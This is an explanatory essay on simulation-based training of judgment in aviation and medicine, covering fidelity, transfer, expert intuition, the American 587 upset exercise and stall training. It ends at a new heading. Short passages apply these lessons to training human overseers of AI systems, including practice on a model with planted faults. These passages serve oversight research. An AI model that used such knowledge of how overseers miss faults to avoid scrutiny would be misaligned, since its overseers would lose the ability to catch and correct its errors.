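# Simulation-based training of high-stakes judgment in aviation and medicine, and what it implies for training AI overseers

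## What simulation training is and when practice can teach judgment

Simulation-based training is practice on an imitation of the real task, followed by feedback. The imitation may be a full airliner cockpit on a moving platform, a plastic torso, a laptop program or a few sheets of paper describing an emergency. Airlines, hospitals, armed forces and nuclear plants all use it for similar reasons. The situations that matter most happen too rarely, and mistakes in them do too much harm, for people to learn to handle them on the job.

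Anaesthetists rarely see some of the emergencies they have to handle. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) reports that anaesthesia-related cardiac arrest occurs in 1.4 per 10,000 non-cardiac paediatric patients. A Portuguese survey, *Practice of debriefing of critical events*, covered 186 anaesthetists, including 110 consultants. Only 12 of the consultants had ever witnessed malignant hyperthermia, a reaction to anaesthetic drugs that overheats the body and can kill quickly if untreated. Only 38 had seen a patient who needed a surgical airway, a cut through the neck into the windpipe. Without simulation, most of these consultants would have had no practice at treating malignant hyperthermia when they met their first case.

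Trainers describe a simulator by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real thing. Physical fidelity is how closely it matches in appearance and motion. Functional fidelity is how closely it matches in the cues a trainee has to read and the decisions that depend on them. A simulator can be strong in one and weak in the other. A paper case with well-chosen laboratory values can present a doctor with the same decision as a real patient would, while a lifelike manikin whose skin never changes colour may lack the sign the doctor needs to decide.

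### The main kinds of simulation

Simulation is a much wider field than training on robotic manikins. *History of Anesthesia Simulation* (Torsher, 2024) observes that a manikin surrounded by clinical equipment is what many people picture first when they think of simulation.

A full flight simulator is a replica cockpit with working instruments, mounted on six motorised legs and facing a wide projected view. In a typical session, a captain and a first officer run their checklists, line up on the runway and begin the takeoff. An instructor behind them fails one engine as the aircraft nears flying speed. The pilots have a second or two to react. They then fly away on the remaining engine, work through the checklist and come back to land. The instructor can then put the aircraft back on the runway and have them do it again in a crosswind.

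A surgical task trainer teaches hand skills and little else. For keyhole surgery, it is often a box with a camera inside and openings for two long instruments. The trainee watches a screen while picking up small rubber objects with one instrument, passing them in mid-air to the other and placing them on pegs. The trainee then reverses the exercise. An instructor times the work and counts the drops.

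In a manikin-based crisis simulation, a team treats a computer-driven manikin that breathes, has a pulse and responds to drugs. American centres have used a scenario in which the patient develops malignant hyperthermia in the recovery unit after an operation. The manikin cannot run a fever, so an actor playing a staff member says the patient feels warm. The anaesthetist has to diagnose the condition from the signs, send for the antidote and organise the help that arrives. The trainees then have a debrief, a guided discussion in which they compare what they did with what they should have noticed and done.

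A virtual patient is a computer program. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), an American body that funded much of the early work on simulators, describes one for cardiac arrest in *Graphical Anesthesia Simulators Gain Widespread Use*. The trainee treats a series of dangerous heart rhythms on screen. If the resuscitation falters, a built-in expert system can outline the most important treatments or take over the case. At the end, it lists the trainee's correct actions and errors.

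A tabletop drill needs no equipment beyond a script. For example, a facilitator tells a hospital's managers and senior clinicians that a bus has overturned and forty casualties are on their way. Each participant explains what they would do. Ten minutes later, the facilitator adds that the scanner has broken down. The participants practice only setting priorities and working out who needs to tell what to whom, without treating any patients.

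### From the Link trainer to the operating room

The American inventor Edwin Link built his flight trainer in 1929, using bellows from his father's organ factory to tilt a wooden cockpit. Demand for it grew in 1934, when the US Army took over carrying airmail and lost a number of pilots who had little practice flying on instruments. Airlines later bought replicas of particular aircraft cockpits. As motion systems and computer-generated views improved, the airlines moved their most dangerous exercises, such as deliberate engine failures, from real aircraft to simulators.

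Medicine borrowed the idea in the 1980s. At Stanford, the anaesthetist David Gaba led a group that built a simulated operating room around a manikin. According to Husson University's *SIM timeline*, the aim was to bring aviation's crew resource management into a realistic clinical setting. Crew resource management, usually called crisis resource management in medicine, is training in how to lead, communicate and divide work during emergencies. *A comprehensive anesthesia simulation environment* (1988) reports that 21 subjects found the experience highly realistic, although the manikin could not move and gave few physical signs, some of which were confusing.

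The first courses followed in 1990. *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly* (Gaba, 1995) describes them as mainly several hours of scenarios, each with a detailed debrief over the videotape. The instructors covered the medicine of each case but concentrated on general habits, such as sharing out the work and constantly reassessing the patient. When a centre in Boston took up the course, 262 physicians attended its workshops in the first year or so. The evidence of benefit at that stage came from trainees' written self-assessments months later, in which high percentages believed that they asked for help more effectively and led better. Such replies can show that doctors valued the course, but not that anyone handled a real emergency differently.

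### Technique, procedure and judgment

An engine failure at takeoff calls for three different things from a pilot, and simulators do not teach them equally easily.

Technique is skill with the hands and feet. When an engine on one wing fails, the thrust on the other side swings the nose towards the failed engine. The pilot has to press the rudder pedal on the working engine's side, promptly and by the right amount, while holding the nose at an angle that preserves speed.

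The crew follows a procedure that sets which actions to take and in what order. Before every takeoff, they work out a decision speed for that runway, weight and weather. They brake if an engine fails below that speed, but continue if it fails above it, because too little runway remains to stop. Once safely airborne, they confirm which engine has failed, secure it and run the checklist. Other people worked out these steps before the flight, so the pilots need only know them and carry them out.

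Judgment means recognising what kind of situation one is in and choosing what to do when no procedure settles it. A crew might hear a loud bang just below decision speed while the engine instruments look normal, which could mean a burst tyre. Or they might be flying on one engine when it begins to run hot, with fog closing in on the airport behind them and a longer runway half an hour ahead. In 2009 a US Airways flight out of New York struck geese and lost thrust in both engines below 3,000 feet. The checklist for a double engine failure was written for an aircraft at cruising height with time to spare. The captain concluded that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

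Trainees can learn technique by repetition, and an instructor can check procedure against a list. Judgment is harder to practise because a trainee who sees the same case twice may remember the answer, so scenario writers who want to teach judgment vary their cases.

### What carries over to the job

Transfer is the effect of training on performance outside the training. It is near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, as when a pilot who has rehearsed an engine failure in the simulator has the same failure in the same type of aircraft. It is far when the resemblance is slight, as it would be if engine-failure drills helped a crew manage an electrical fault they had never rehearsed. People who speak of training judgment mostly hope for far transfer.

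Training can also make performance on the real task worse, which is called negative transfer. A simulator with lighter rudder pedals than the aircraft teaches pilots to press too gently. More subtly, a crew that has always practiced engine failures at the same moment of the takeoff learns to mistake any bang at that moment for an engine failure.

Simulation needs to transfer more skill to real work when it replaces real experience than when it supplements it. An anaesthetist who spends one day a year with a manikin misses almost no real cases, so the day is worthwhile if it adds anything useful. A trainee pilot who counts simulator hours in place of flying hours loses real practice, including incidental lessons about weather, fatigue and air traffic control that nobody thought to write into a scenario. Aviation researchers measure this trade-off with the transfer effectiveness ratio, the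 hours of real practice saved per hour in the simulator. When an event is so rare that an anaesthetist will probably never see it, as with malignant hyperthermia, simulating it displaces no real practice.

### How experts recognise a situation

Whether simulated cases can build judgment depends on how experienced people make good decisions. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders, who have to act before they have time to list and weigh their options. The commanders usually considered only one course of action, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

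*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how a fire commander chooses an action. The commander draws on patterns from earlier fires to think of a plausible action, then imagines carrying it out in the current building. If it would work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it or, if there is no easy modification, turns to the next most plausible action and tests it the same way. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

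On this account, experience supplies a stock of patterns, estimated at 50,000 to 100,000 for chess masters. Herbert Simon, whose work on chess underlies the theory, said that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." The patterns need not all come from real events. Kahneman and Klein credit the fire commanders with more than a decade of real and virtual experience, and suppose that they learned from fires they had only imagined or discussed with colleagues. This is the best theoretical reason to expect simulation to help with judgment.

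Experts often find it hard to describe the patterns they recognise. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues then became part of a training programme for new nurses. Anyone building a simulator to train judgment likewise needs to identify the cues experts use first, because trainees cannot learn to recognise cues that the scenarios leave out.

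Kahneman and Klein acknowledge a weakness in this research. Studies of this kind usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, so they can show how respected practitioners decide and how those practitioners differ from novices, but not that their decisions were the best available.

### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, spent much of his career studying how confident judgments go wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. When he and Klein compared their views, both expected to disagree, but they came to agree on when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

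One condition is that the environment must offer regular cues, meaning signs that a person could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information is little help in predicting where a particular share price is heading, because the price already reflects whatever is known. Cues can be regular without being perfectly reliable. Poker meets the condition because skilful play improves a player's chances, even though good bets sometimes lose.

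The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decision-making only under specifiable conditions.

A simulator can provide frequent practice and quick feedback, such as ten rare emergencies in a week with the correct answer within minutes of each, but it cannot supply regularity that the real task lacks. Scripted scenarios may even be more regular than the real task. If every scripted patient with a given disease shows the same three signs in the same order, trainees will learn a pattern that real patients do not follow, and they will feel as sure of it as of a real one. Kahneman and Klein warn that people have no reliable inner signal that separates a sound intuition from a faulty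 one. A trainee's rising confidence is therefore poor evidence that the training has worked.

They add that professionals are usually expert in only some parts of their work, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much less good at sensing fraud, and doctors and nurses judge some things well and others badly. Even within a familiar task, professionals will meet cases they have had no chance to learn, such as a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's structure. Klein argues that real experts can often tell when a case fits no known pattern, and that this is part of their expertise. For situations nobody has rehearsed, the most that practice can offer may be the ability to notice in time that the usual answer will not work, even if the trainee does not know the right one.

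### Kind and wicked learning environments

*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" environments, where experience teaches well, and "wicked" ones, where it teaches badly. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and reliable. Hogarth's example is the weather forecaster, who soon finds out whether it rained. Feedback in a wicked environment is absent or biased, as it is for the emergency-room physician, his other example, who often does not hear how patients fared after passing them on.

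Experience in a wicked environment can teach people false lessons. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, so more years on the ward would only have made him more confident in his hunches.

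*Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes a later paper on this idea, which distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. Learning is kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they do not. A simulator is always a different setting from the job, so learning in one can still be wicked, even with perfect feedback, if what trainees see and hear differs from what they will encounter at work.

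### Why years on the job do not guarantee judgment

If experience taught judgment dependably, doctors with longer careers would give better care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, looked for this pattern in studies published between 1966 and June 2004. They included studies that measured doctors' knowledge or the quality of their care, covered at least 20 doctors, and recorded either age or years since qualification. They found 59 articles with 62 evaluations.

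| Relationship with years in practice or age | Evaluations (of 62) |
|---|---|
| Performance fell on every outcome | 32 (52%) |
| Performance fell on some outcomes, no association on others | 13 (21%) |
| Performance rose, peaked and then fell | 2 (3%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) |
| Performance rose on some outcomes, no association on others | 1 (2%) |
| Performance rose on every outcome | 1 (2%) |

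The pattern was most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies found a decline. There was less evidence on patient outcomes. The strongest study followed 39,007 patients hospitalised with heart attacks and treated by 4,546 doctors. It found that mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

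These results do not mean that practice makes doctors worse. Most of the studies compared older with younger doctors at one point in time, so a doctor who trained before a treatment existed may score badly without having lost any skill. Many of the measures reward keeping up with current guidelines, which is different from handling an unclear case. Years in practice are also a crude measure of experience. In *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, which tested 263 Japanese trainee physicians on written cases, quality rose rapidly over the first 100 to 200 patients and then tapered off. Early practice seems to teach a good deal, but Choudhry and colleagues undermine the assumption that the learning continues by itself for thirty years.

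A more direct test is to put experienced specialists into a simulated emergency. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers at eight American simulation centres tested 263 board-certified anaesthetists, who had passed national specialty examinations and had an average of nine years of clinical experience. The participants were already attending a training course and volunteered to be filmed. The researchers staged 284 crises of about 20 minutes each, using four scenarios: hidden bleeding during keyhole surgery, poisoning by local anaesthetic, malignant hyperthermia, and an unstable heart rhythm followed by a heart attack. A second anaesthetist waited outside until somebody called for help or 12 minutes had passed. An independent panel of experts had agreed on 72 essential steps across the scenarios, and trained raters scored the recordings.

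The typical participant completed 81% of the essential steps, but at least four steps were missed in 46% of the encounters. Raters judged that the anaesthetist in charge performed at the level of a board-certified specialist in 198 of the 284 encounters (70%). For local anaesthetic poisoning, the figure was 57%. With the second anaesthetist's help, the team earned a satisfactory rating in about a third of the encounters where the anaesthetist in charge had been rated unsatisfactory.

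The anaesthetists usually handled basic technique well. They were weaker at stepping up treatment when the usual measures were failing, departing from a routine, and telling a colleague to change course. In the poisoning scenario, all 81 managed the patient's airway and 76 gave the antidote, but only 6 then adapted the standard resuscitation routine, which includes drugs that guidelines advise doctors to reduce or avoid in this condition. In the malignant hyperthermia scenario, 55 of 60 sent for the cart that holds the antidote, but only 46 gave any of it. In the bleeding scenario, 18 of 67 never asked the surgeon to open the abdomen.

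More experienced doctors did not appear to perform better. Participants under 40 had 2.7 times the odds of a satisfactory rating compared with those over 50, although the older group was small and the younger doctors had probably received more training in crisis management. Earlier simulation experience did not predict better performance either, but this is weak evidence against simulation because the researchers asked only whether participants had any such experience, not how much, how recent or what kind.

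There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. The room and the team were unfamiliar, and some people take a simulated patient less seriously than a real one. Raters who scored the same encounter disagreed about the overall verdict in 11 of 39 cases. Against that, the volunteers were younger and more likely to work in teaching hospitals than American anaesthetists generally, and the researchers used the more favourable score wherever raters differed on the steps or the verdict. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, a follow-up with some of the same doctors, calculated that an assessor would need more than 20 scenarios to score an individual reliably, because performance may depend heavily on the particular crisis. The results therefore describe the group much better than any one member. They also fit the idea of patchy expertise, in which a doctor who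 does well in one emergency may do poorly in the next.

The researchers suggested several reasons why working specialists might not notice gaps of this size among themselves. Crises are rare, colleagues step in, weaker doctors may take simpler cases, and a team may attribute a death to the patient's illness. In Hogarth's terms, this is a wicked environment, where a doctor can spend a long career without getting the feedback that would have corrected them.

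### Why the question arises for AI overseers

An AI overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's actions or research and decides whether to accept, question or stop them. The work is too new for anyone to have decades of experience. Serious faults may be rare, and an overseer who approves a faulty output may never find out. Kahneman and Klein argued in 2009 that algorithms that replace human judgment must remain under human supervision, and cited evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. Simulated cases with known answers could give overseers the practice and feedback that the job lacks, if the signs of a fault are regular enough to learn.

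## Building the simulator: how real it must be

A designer has to decide which kind of realism to pay for. Physical fidelity requires machinery, such as hydraulic legs, projectors and replica panels, and technicians to maintain it. Functional fidelity mostly requires research to find out which cues experts use, and then to measure how the aircraft or the patient behaves in the emergency that the trainee will face. Those measurements can be hard to get for the rarest emergencies.

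Expensive simulators can also reduce how much people practise. In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go explain that many smaller airlines have limited access to approved simulators. Few exist for some aircraft, and the airline has to pay for the machine, its maintenance and the pilots' travel. A cheaper device that taught nearly as much per hour could teach more in total because pilots could use it more.

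### Motion platforms

The moving platform is one of the most expensive parts of a full flight simulator. Its six legs can tilt and jolt the cockpit, but they can extend only a short distance, so the platform can imitate the start of a movement much better than a long, hard turn or a dive.

*The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer* (Vaden, 2002; also published as a journal article in 2005) reviewed 11 experiments on whether motion improves training. Only seven gave enough information to calculate an effect size. Their combined effect was d = 0.16 in favour of motion, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. This means the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of pilots trained without it, compared with 50% if motion made no difference. The result contradicted an earlier meta-analysis,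 and Vaden urged caution because the studies were few and had flaws. Their results also varied less than chance alone would predict, so the review could not estimate whether motion matters more for some tasks than others.

A larger meta-analysis by de Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012), *Training Effectiveness of Whole-Body Flight Simulator Motion*, suggests that simulator motion helps mainly people with no flying experience who are learning to control aircraft that are hard to keep steady. There was little sign that it helped experienced pilots practise standard manoeuvres.

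The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, ran three trials with experienced pilots. In each trial, one group trained in a full flight simulator with the motion on and another trained in the same simulator with it off. Both groups then took a test with the motion on. The researchers chose manoeuvres that should depend on motion, such as an engine failure just after takeoff, when the pilot can no longer see the runway and has to control the nose in two directions at once. Sparko and colleagues report no operationally relevant differences between the groups in any of the trials, whether the simulator represented a small turboprop or a four-engine jumbo jet.

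In all three trials, however, a moving simulator stood in for the aircraft. The results therefore show that pilots can learn to fly a moving simulator by training in a stationary one, but not whether the two prepare them equally well for real flight. In a small project that came closer to testing this, six pilots qualified on a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a device with no motion platform, though its seats vibrated and moved up and down. The pilots and their instructors described the change to the real aircraft as seamless, but there was no comparison group.

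### Costly and cheap simulators in medicine

Medical researchers have found much the same. In *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning*, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) observed that most studies of expensive simulators compare them with no training at all. These studies can show that practice works, but not that the expensive features help. They therefore collected 24 studies that compared an expensive simulator with a cheap one. These covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical technique, and managing complex emergencies such as cardiac arrest.

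Training on either costly or cheaper simulators was better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the costly ones. The average differences were only 1% to 2%, even though the price of a costly simulator could approach six figures.

This makes sense if trainees learn mainly from the cues relevant to the task. A student learning to tell one heart murmur from another needs an accurate sound, which a good recording can provide. A lifelike plastic chest helps the student learn where to place the stethoscope but adds little to recognising the murmur. The cheap simulators in these studies often lacked only physical fidelity, so the findings do not show that a simulator can get the important cues wrong without harming the training.

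### When high fidelity is worth paying for

Averages can also hide the tasks and trainees for which realism matters. Sometimes the cue is a physical sensation. Shortly before an airliner stalls, disturbed air shakes the airframe, an effect pilots call buffet. A test pilot in an FAA study of stall training said that in the real aircraft the shaking is disorienting and so strong that a pilot cannot read the instruments. A pilot who has felt only a mild tremble in the simulator has not practised recovering under those conditions.

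The physical steps of a task can matter too. In the malignant hyperthermia scenario described earlier, more anaesthetists sent for the antidote than gave any of it. If trainees could give the drug with one click on a screen, the exercise might never reveal that some people send for it but don't give it.

Weaker trainees may need a more demanding simulator than average ones. The FAA researchers suggested that the average pilot might learn equally well on an easy or a difficult model of the aircraft, but that only the difficult one would expose a pilot with marginal technique. Most trials would miss this because they compare group averages.

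Accuracy also matters more when trainees will never practise the real thing. A student pilot who learns a slightly wrong way to land in the simulator will find out on the first few real landings. But airline pilots do not practise stalls on passenger flights, so a pilot may hold a false belief about stalls for an entire career. Trainees are therefore least likely to discover a simulator's errors in the exercises that most need one.

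### American 587 and the upset-recovery exercise

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York behind another large jet and twice flew through its wake, the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind. After the second encounter, the first officer pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other, several times in under seven seconds. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600, slid further sideways with each reversal until the load on the tail fin reached about twice the maximum expected in service. The fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. According to *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft would have steadied itself if he had stopped at any point before the fin failed.

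The first officer had taken American's course on recovering from upsets, situations in which an aircraft has rolled or pitched far beyond its normal range. The airline began developing the course in 1996, after a review of a decade of airliner accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, then pressed a button that made the simulated aircraft roll about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other.

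Pilots who reacted quickly could have stopped the roll before it got that far, so the programmers disabled the controls that would have stopped it. The wheel and rudder pedals had no effect until the aircraft reached 50 degrees of bank or 10 seconds had passed, and they then regained their effect over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know this, and their instructors urged them to react fast. The exercise differed from the aircraft in several ways that mattered:

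| What the pilot relies on | A300-600 in flight | Simulator exercise |
|---|---|---|
| How far a wake rolls a large airliner | Usually 30° or less by pilots' own estimates, and never more than 60° | Past 90° by design |
| Response to the controls at the start | The aircraft responds to both wheel and pedals | None |
| Furthest pedal travel at 240 knots | 7.9° | 10.3° to 18.9° when pilots pushed fully |
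| Sideways motion and load after large rudder inputs | Large | Not portrayed |

After the accident, investigators had six pilots fly the exercise repeatedly. In four of the runs, the pilots followed set instructions that ranged from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every method. Pilots who used full rudder reached almost the same maximum bank as those who used none, so the exercise could not teach pilots how much rudder was too much.

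The exercise could instead teach pilots several false lessons. They might come to expect a wake to roll a large airliner onto its side, and learn to apply full controls at once and hold them there while waiting for the aircraft to respond. They might also learn to attribute any violent motion to the wake, because their own inputs seemed to do nothing in the simulator. On Flight 587, the controls worked immediately. The NTSB thought the first officer might have taken the sudden roll to the right for a second jolt from the wake, like the reversal in the exercise, and pushed the opposite pedal to counter it.

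In 1997 one of the airline's own flight operations managers warned it that the simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in this kind of flying and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. Airbus's chief test pilot also warned the airline that training simulators were especially inaccurate at large sideways angles. The airline said that it had kept its exercises within the range of valid data and had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Even if that was true, the exercise had switched off the pilot's controls, and accurate tables could not make up for that.

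The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs, which overloaded the fin. It listed the A300-600's rudder design and elements of the airline's course as contributing factors. The investigators wrote only that the simulator exercise "could have" given him an exaggerated view of wakes and "may have" contributed to his misreading of the aircraft's motion.

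Other factors may have contributed. The A300-600 had the lightest rudder pedals of the airliners the NTSB compared, and the same pedal movement had twice the effect at 250 knots as at 165, so the first officer may have meant to use only part of the rudder. He also had a history of overreacting to wakes. A captain who flew with him in 1997 remembered him making rapid, full rudder inputs after a minor encounter and insisting that the course had taught him to do so. He had attended the classroom part of the course that March but did not fly the simulator sessions until November, so he may have picked up the habit in the classroom or before the course.

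American later changed the exercise. The instructor now puts the simulator into an upset, freezes it while the pilot studies the situation, then hands over working controls. The instructor no longer mentions a heavy jet ahead. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because it was less likely to teach them something untrue.

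### Stall training that rewarded holding altitude

Airlines also taught a misleading lesson about stalls for much longer. A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, which makes the smooth flow over the top break away and lift fall. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already losing height.

For decades, simulators could not reproduce a full stall, so pilots practised approaching one. When a device called a stick shaker rattled the control column to warn that a stall was near, they learned to add power and lose as little height as possible. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010), Dave Carbaugh, a Boeing chief pilot, criticized this as often a scripted exercise flown to prepare for a test. Pilots usually flew it at 5,000 to 10,000 feet, although recent accidents had happened either at high altitude or on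 the approach to land. A United Airlines captain added that few pilots, if any, had trained for stalls with the autopilot on, which was how most of them encountered one.

In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, recalls that he never thought anyone mistook this drill for a real stall recovery until a DC-8 cargo jet crashed in Virginia in 1996, killing six. A company manager had insisted on recovering from stalls with power, and the technique appeared to work in the company's simulator. When the crew deliberately stalled the real aircraft during a check flight, they kept the nose high all the way down.

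Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo on 12 February 2009, killing 50 people. AIN's *NTSB: crew failings led to Colgan crash* (2010) summarises the official finding that the captain responded wrongly to the stick shaker, which led to a stall from which the aircraft did not recover. He pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, then fought the stick pusher, which lowers the nose automatically.

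Cox argues that pulling back on the column fitted the captain's learned goal of level flight. The NTSB disagreed, and its findings, reproduced in Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*, describe his inputs as "inconsistent with his training" and more typical of startle and confusion. The drill did not teach pilots to pull back hard, so the crash is weak evidence that training gave him the wrong reflex. It is better evidence of gaps in the training. The NTSB noted that the industry's standard drill involved no surprise, no autopilot disconnect and no full stall. In *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), its full report on the crash, the NTSB called for training in fully developed, unexpected stalls and asked the FAA to set minimum standards for the simulator models that such training would need.

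The FAA issued new guidance in 2012 and new training rules in 2013. Cox counts 20 stall-related accidents among large jets and turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008. He finds no accident since 2009 in which an airline pilot mishandled a stall, apart from one icing-related stall during a landing in 2014. He credits the new training, but the improvement began before the rules changed. Other safety measures also followed the crash, including a requirement that most new airline pilots have 1,500 flying hours.

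### Testing new models of a stall

Training in full stalls created a problem for simulator builders because most simulator software, which calculates the aircraft's response from measured data, was reliable only up to about the point of the stall warning. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues used the FAA's Boeing 737 simulator to compare ways to extend that range.

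One model was the simulator's existing software, in which a stalling aircraft mainly pitches and hardly rolls. Boeing built another from flight recordings of hundreds of full stalls. Many aircraft types have no such recordings, so a third model used computer calculations, wind-tunnel data from similar aircraft and a test pilot's advice. The researchers made a fourth by adding random rolling to the existing software.

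Nine test pilots, all but one of whom had stalled a 737, flew the models without knowing which was which. They rated each model on 13 statements, and the ratings differed significantly between models on only one. The pilots often disagreed widely, and one might rate a model's effectiveness for training 1 out of 7 while another gave the same model a 6. Some reported strong rolling in the existing model, which had none. Most agreed that the buffet was too weak, even after the researchers had more than doubled it. Expert impressions are evidently an unreliable way to judge a simulator, even when the experts know the real thing well.

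The researchers then briefed 45 airline pilots on the new recovery procedure, which puts lowering the nose ahead of adding power. Before the pilots had practised it, the researchers had them fly a supposed familiarisation approach to Washington and surprised them with a 74-knot tailwind that built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Every pilot eventually recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure and only 19 kept the nose going down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot said "get the nose down" aloud while failing to do it, and afterwards could not explain why.

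Each pilot then trained on one of three models until proficient and took a test on the model built from flight recordings. The average pilot met the desired standard whichever model they had trained on. The groups differed somewhat in recovery time and in whether pilots tried to control the roll too early, but a simple model was good enough to teach the basic procedure.

In the surprise stall, pilots flying the existing model rolled less and lost less height than those flying the model based on real stalls. An airline that tested its pilots only on the easier model would overestimate how well they could cope. Pilots could also miss some mistakes in the simulator, even with better software. At high altitude, those who moved the column abruptly put the simulated aircraft through large swings in g-force but felt little of them, because a platform on legs cannot reproduce those forces. Schroeder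 and colleagues suggested that instructors watch for the swings on the instruments.

### Practising beyond the alarms

Full-stall training also raised the worry that pilots would learn to ignore stall warnings. Pilots must act at the first sign of a stall, but to practise recovering from a full one they have to continue past the warnings. Schroeder and colleagues switched off the stick shaker during the approach to the stall so that nobody would practise ignoring it. A study at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested whether ignoring the warnings in training does any harm. For that study, *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues trained 40 airline pilots in two groups of 20.

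One group of pilots flew the aircraft into each stall, continuing past the successive alarms before recovering. The other group started each exercise in a paused simulator with the problem already present, and recovered as soon as the simulator was unpaused. Both groups practised at low and high altitude. The pilots then faced a surprise stall, caused by a sudden gust while they were looking away from the main display. Finally, they judged whether each of six situations was a stall.

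The first group took an average of 2.36 seconds to react to the surprise, compared with 2.49 for the other group, so going past alarms did not appear to teach pilots to wait. Given the spread of the results, a delay of more than about a fifth of a second is unlikely. The groups also did not differ significantly in steadiness of control or reported stress.

The groups also differed on a few other measures. Pilots who had flown past the alarms felt more time pressure in the surprise stall (66 versus 53 on a 100-point scale) and seemed to push the nose down less forcefully. They were slightly better at recognising stalls, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Four pilots in the paused group, and none in the other, mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall. The researchers concluded that flying into the stall helps pilots recognise one, but they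 tested many measures without correcting for the number, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

*Negative transfer of training*, the longer account of the experiment published by the FAA, reports that the pilots as a whole improved on nearly every measure of stall recovery. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some of that gain may have come from taking the test twice. The results are reassuring about a single 30-minute session tested straight afterwards in the same simulator, but they don't rule out that years of repeating the exercise would teach pilots to wait.

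### Checking the cues

A designer can avoid many of these errors by starting from the decision the trainee has to make and listing the cues it depends on. Some cues show that something is wrong, and others show whether the response is working or making matters worse. American's exercise had plenty of the first kind, but none of the second during the first part of the roll.

The designer then checks that each cue behaves correctly in the conditions where the trainee will use it. Rudder pedals that feel right on the ground may be wrong at 240 knots, and an aircraft model that is accurate in normal flight may be wrong in a stall. Where possible, the check should use recorded measurements, since even test pilots disagree about what feels real. It should also include the mistakes trainees are likely to make, such as pushing the rudder too hard, pulling when they ought to push, or giving the wrong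 drug, to see whether the simulator responds as the aircraft or patient would.

The way a simulator presents a cue also matters. When an actor tells an anaesthetist that the manikin feels warm, the anaesthetist can practise choosing a treatment but not noticing the fever. To teach doctors to notice a fever, the simulator should show the temperature on a monitor among the other readings, with nobody pointing it out. Training overseers on an AI model with a planted fault would have the same weakness if the fault were easier to spot than those that arise naturally.

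Simulators can't reproduce every cue. When one is missing, the designer can stop the exercise before the trainee needs it, or have the instructor explain what the real aircraft or patient would do differently. If trainees would need the missing cue to notice that they are making things worse, they should practise something else.

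## Writing the scenarios: predictable drills and varied ones

A simulator can present every cue accurately and still leave trainees unprepared if each session follows the same script. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail just after takeoff practises flying on the other one, but not working out what has gone wrong. A scenario writer has to choose which events to include and how much of each one trainees should be able to predict.

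### Choosing events from incident records

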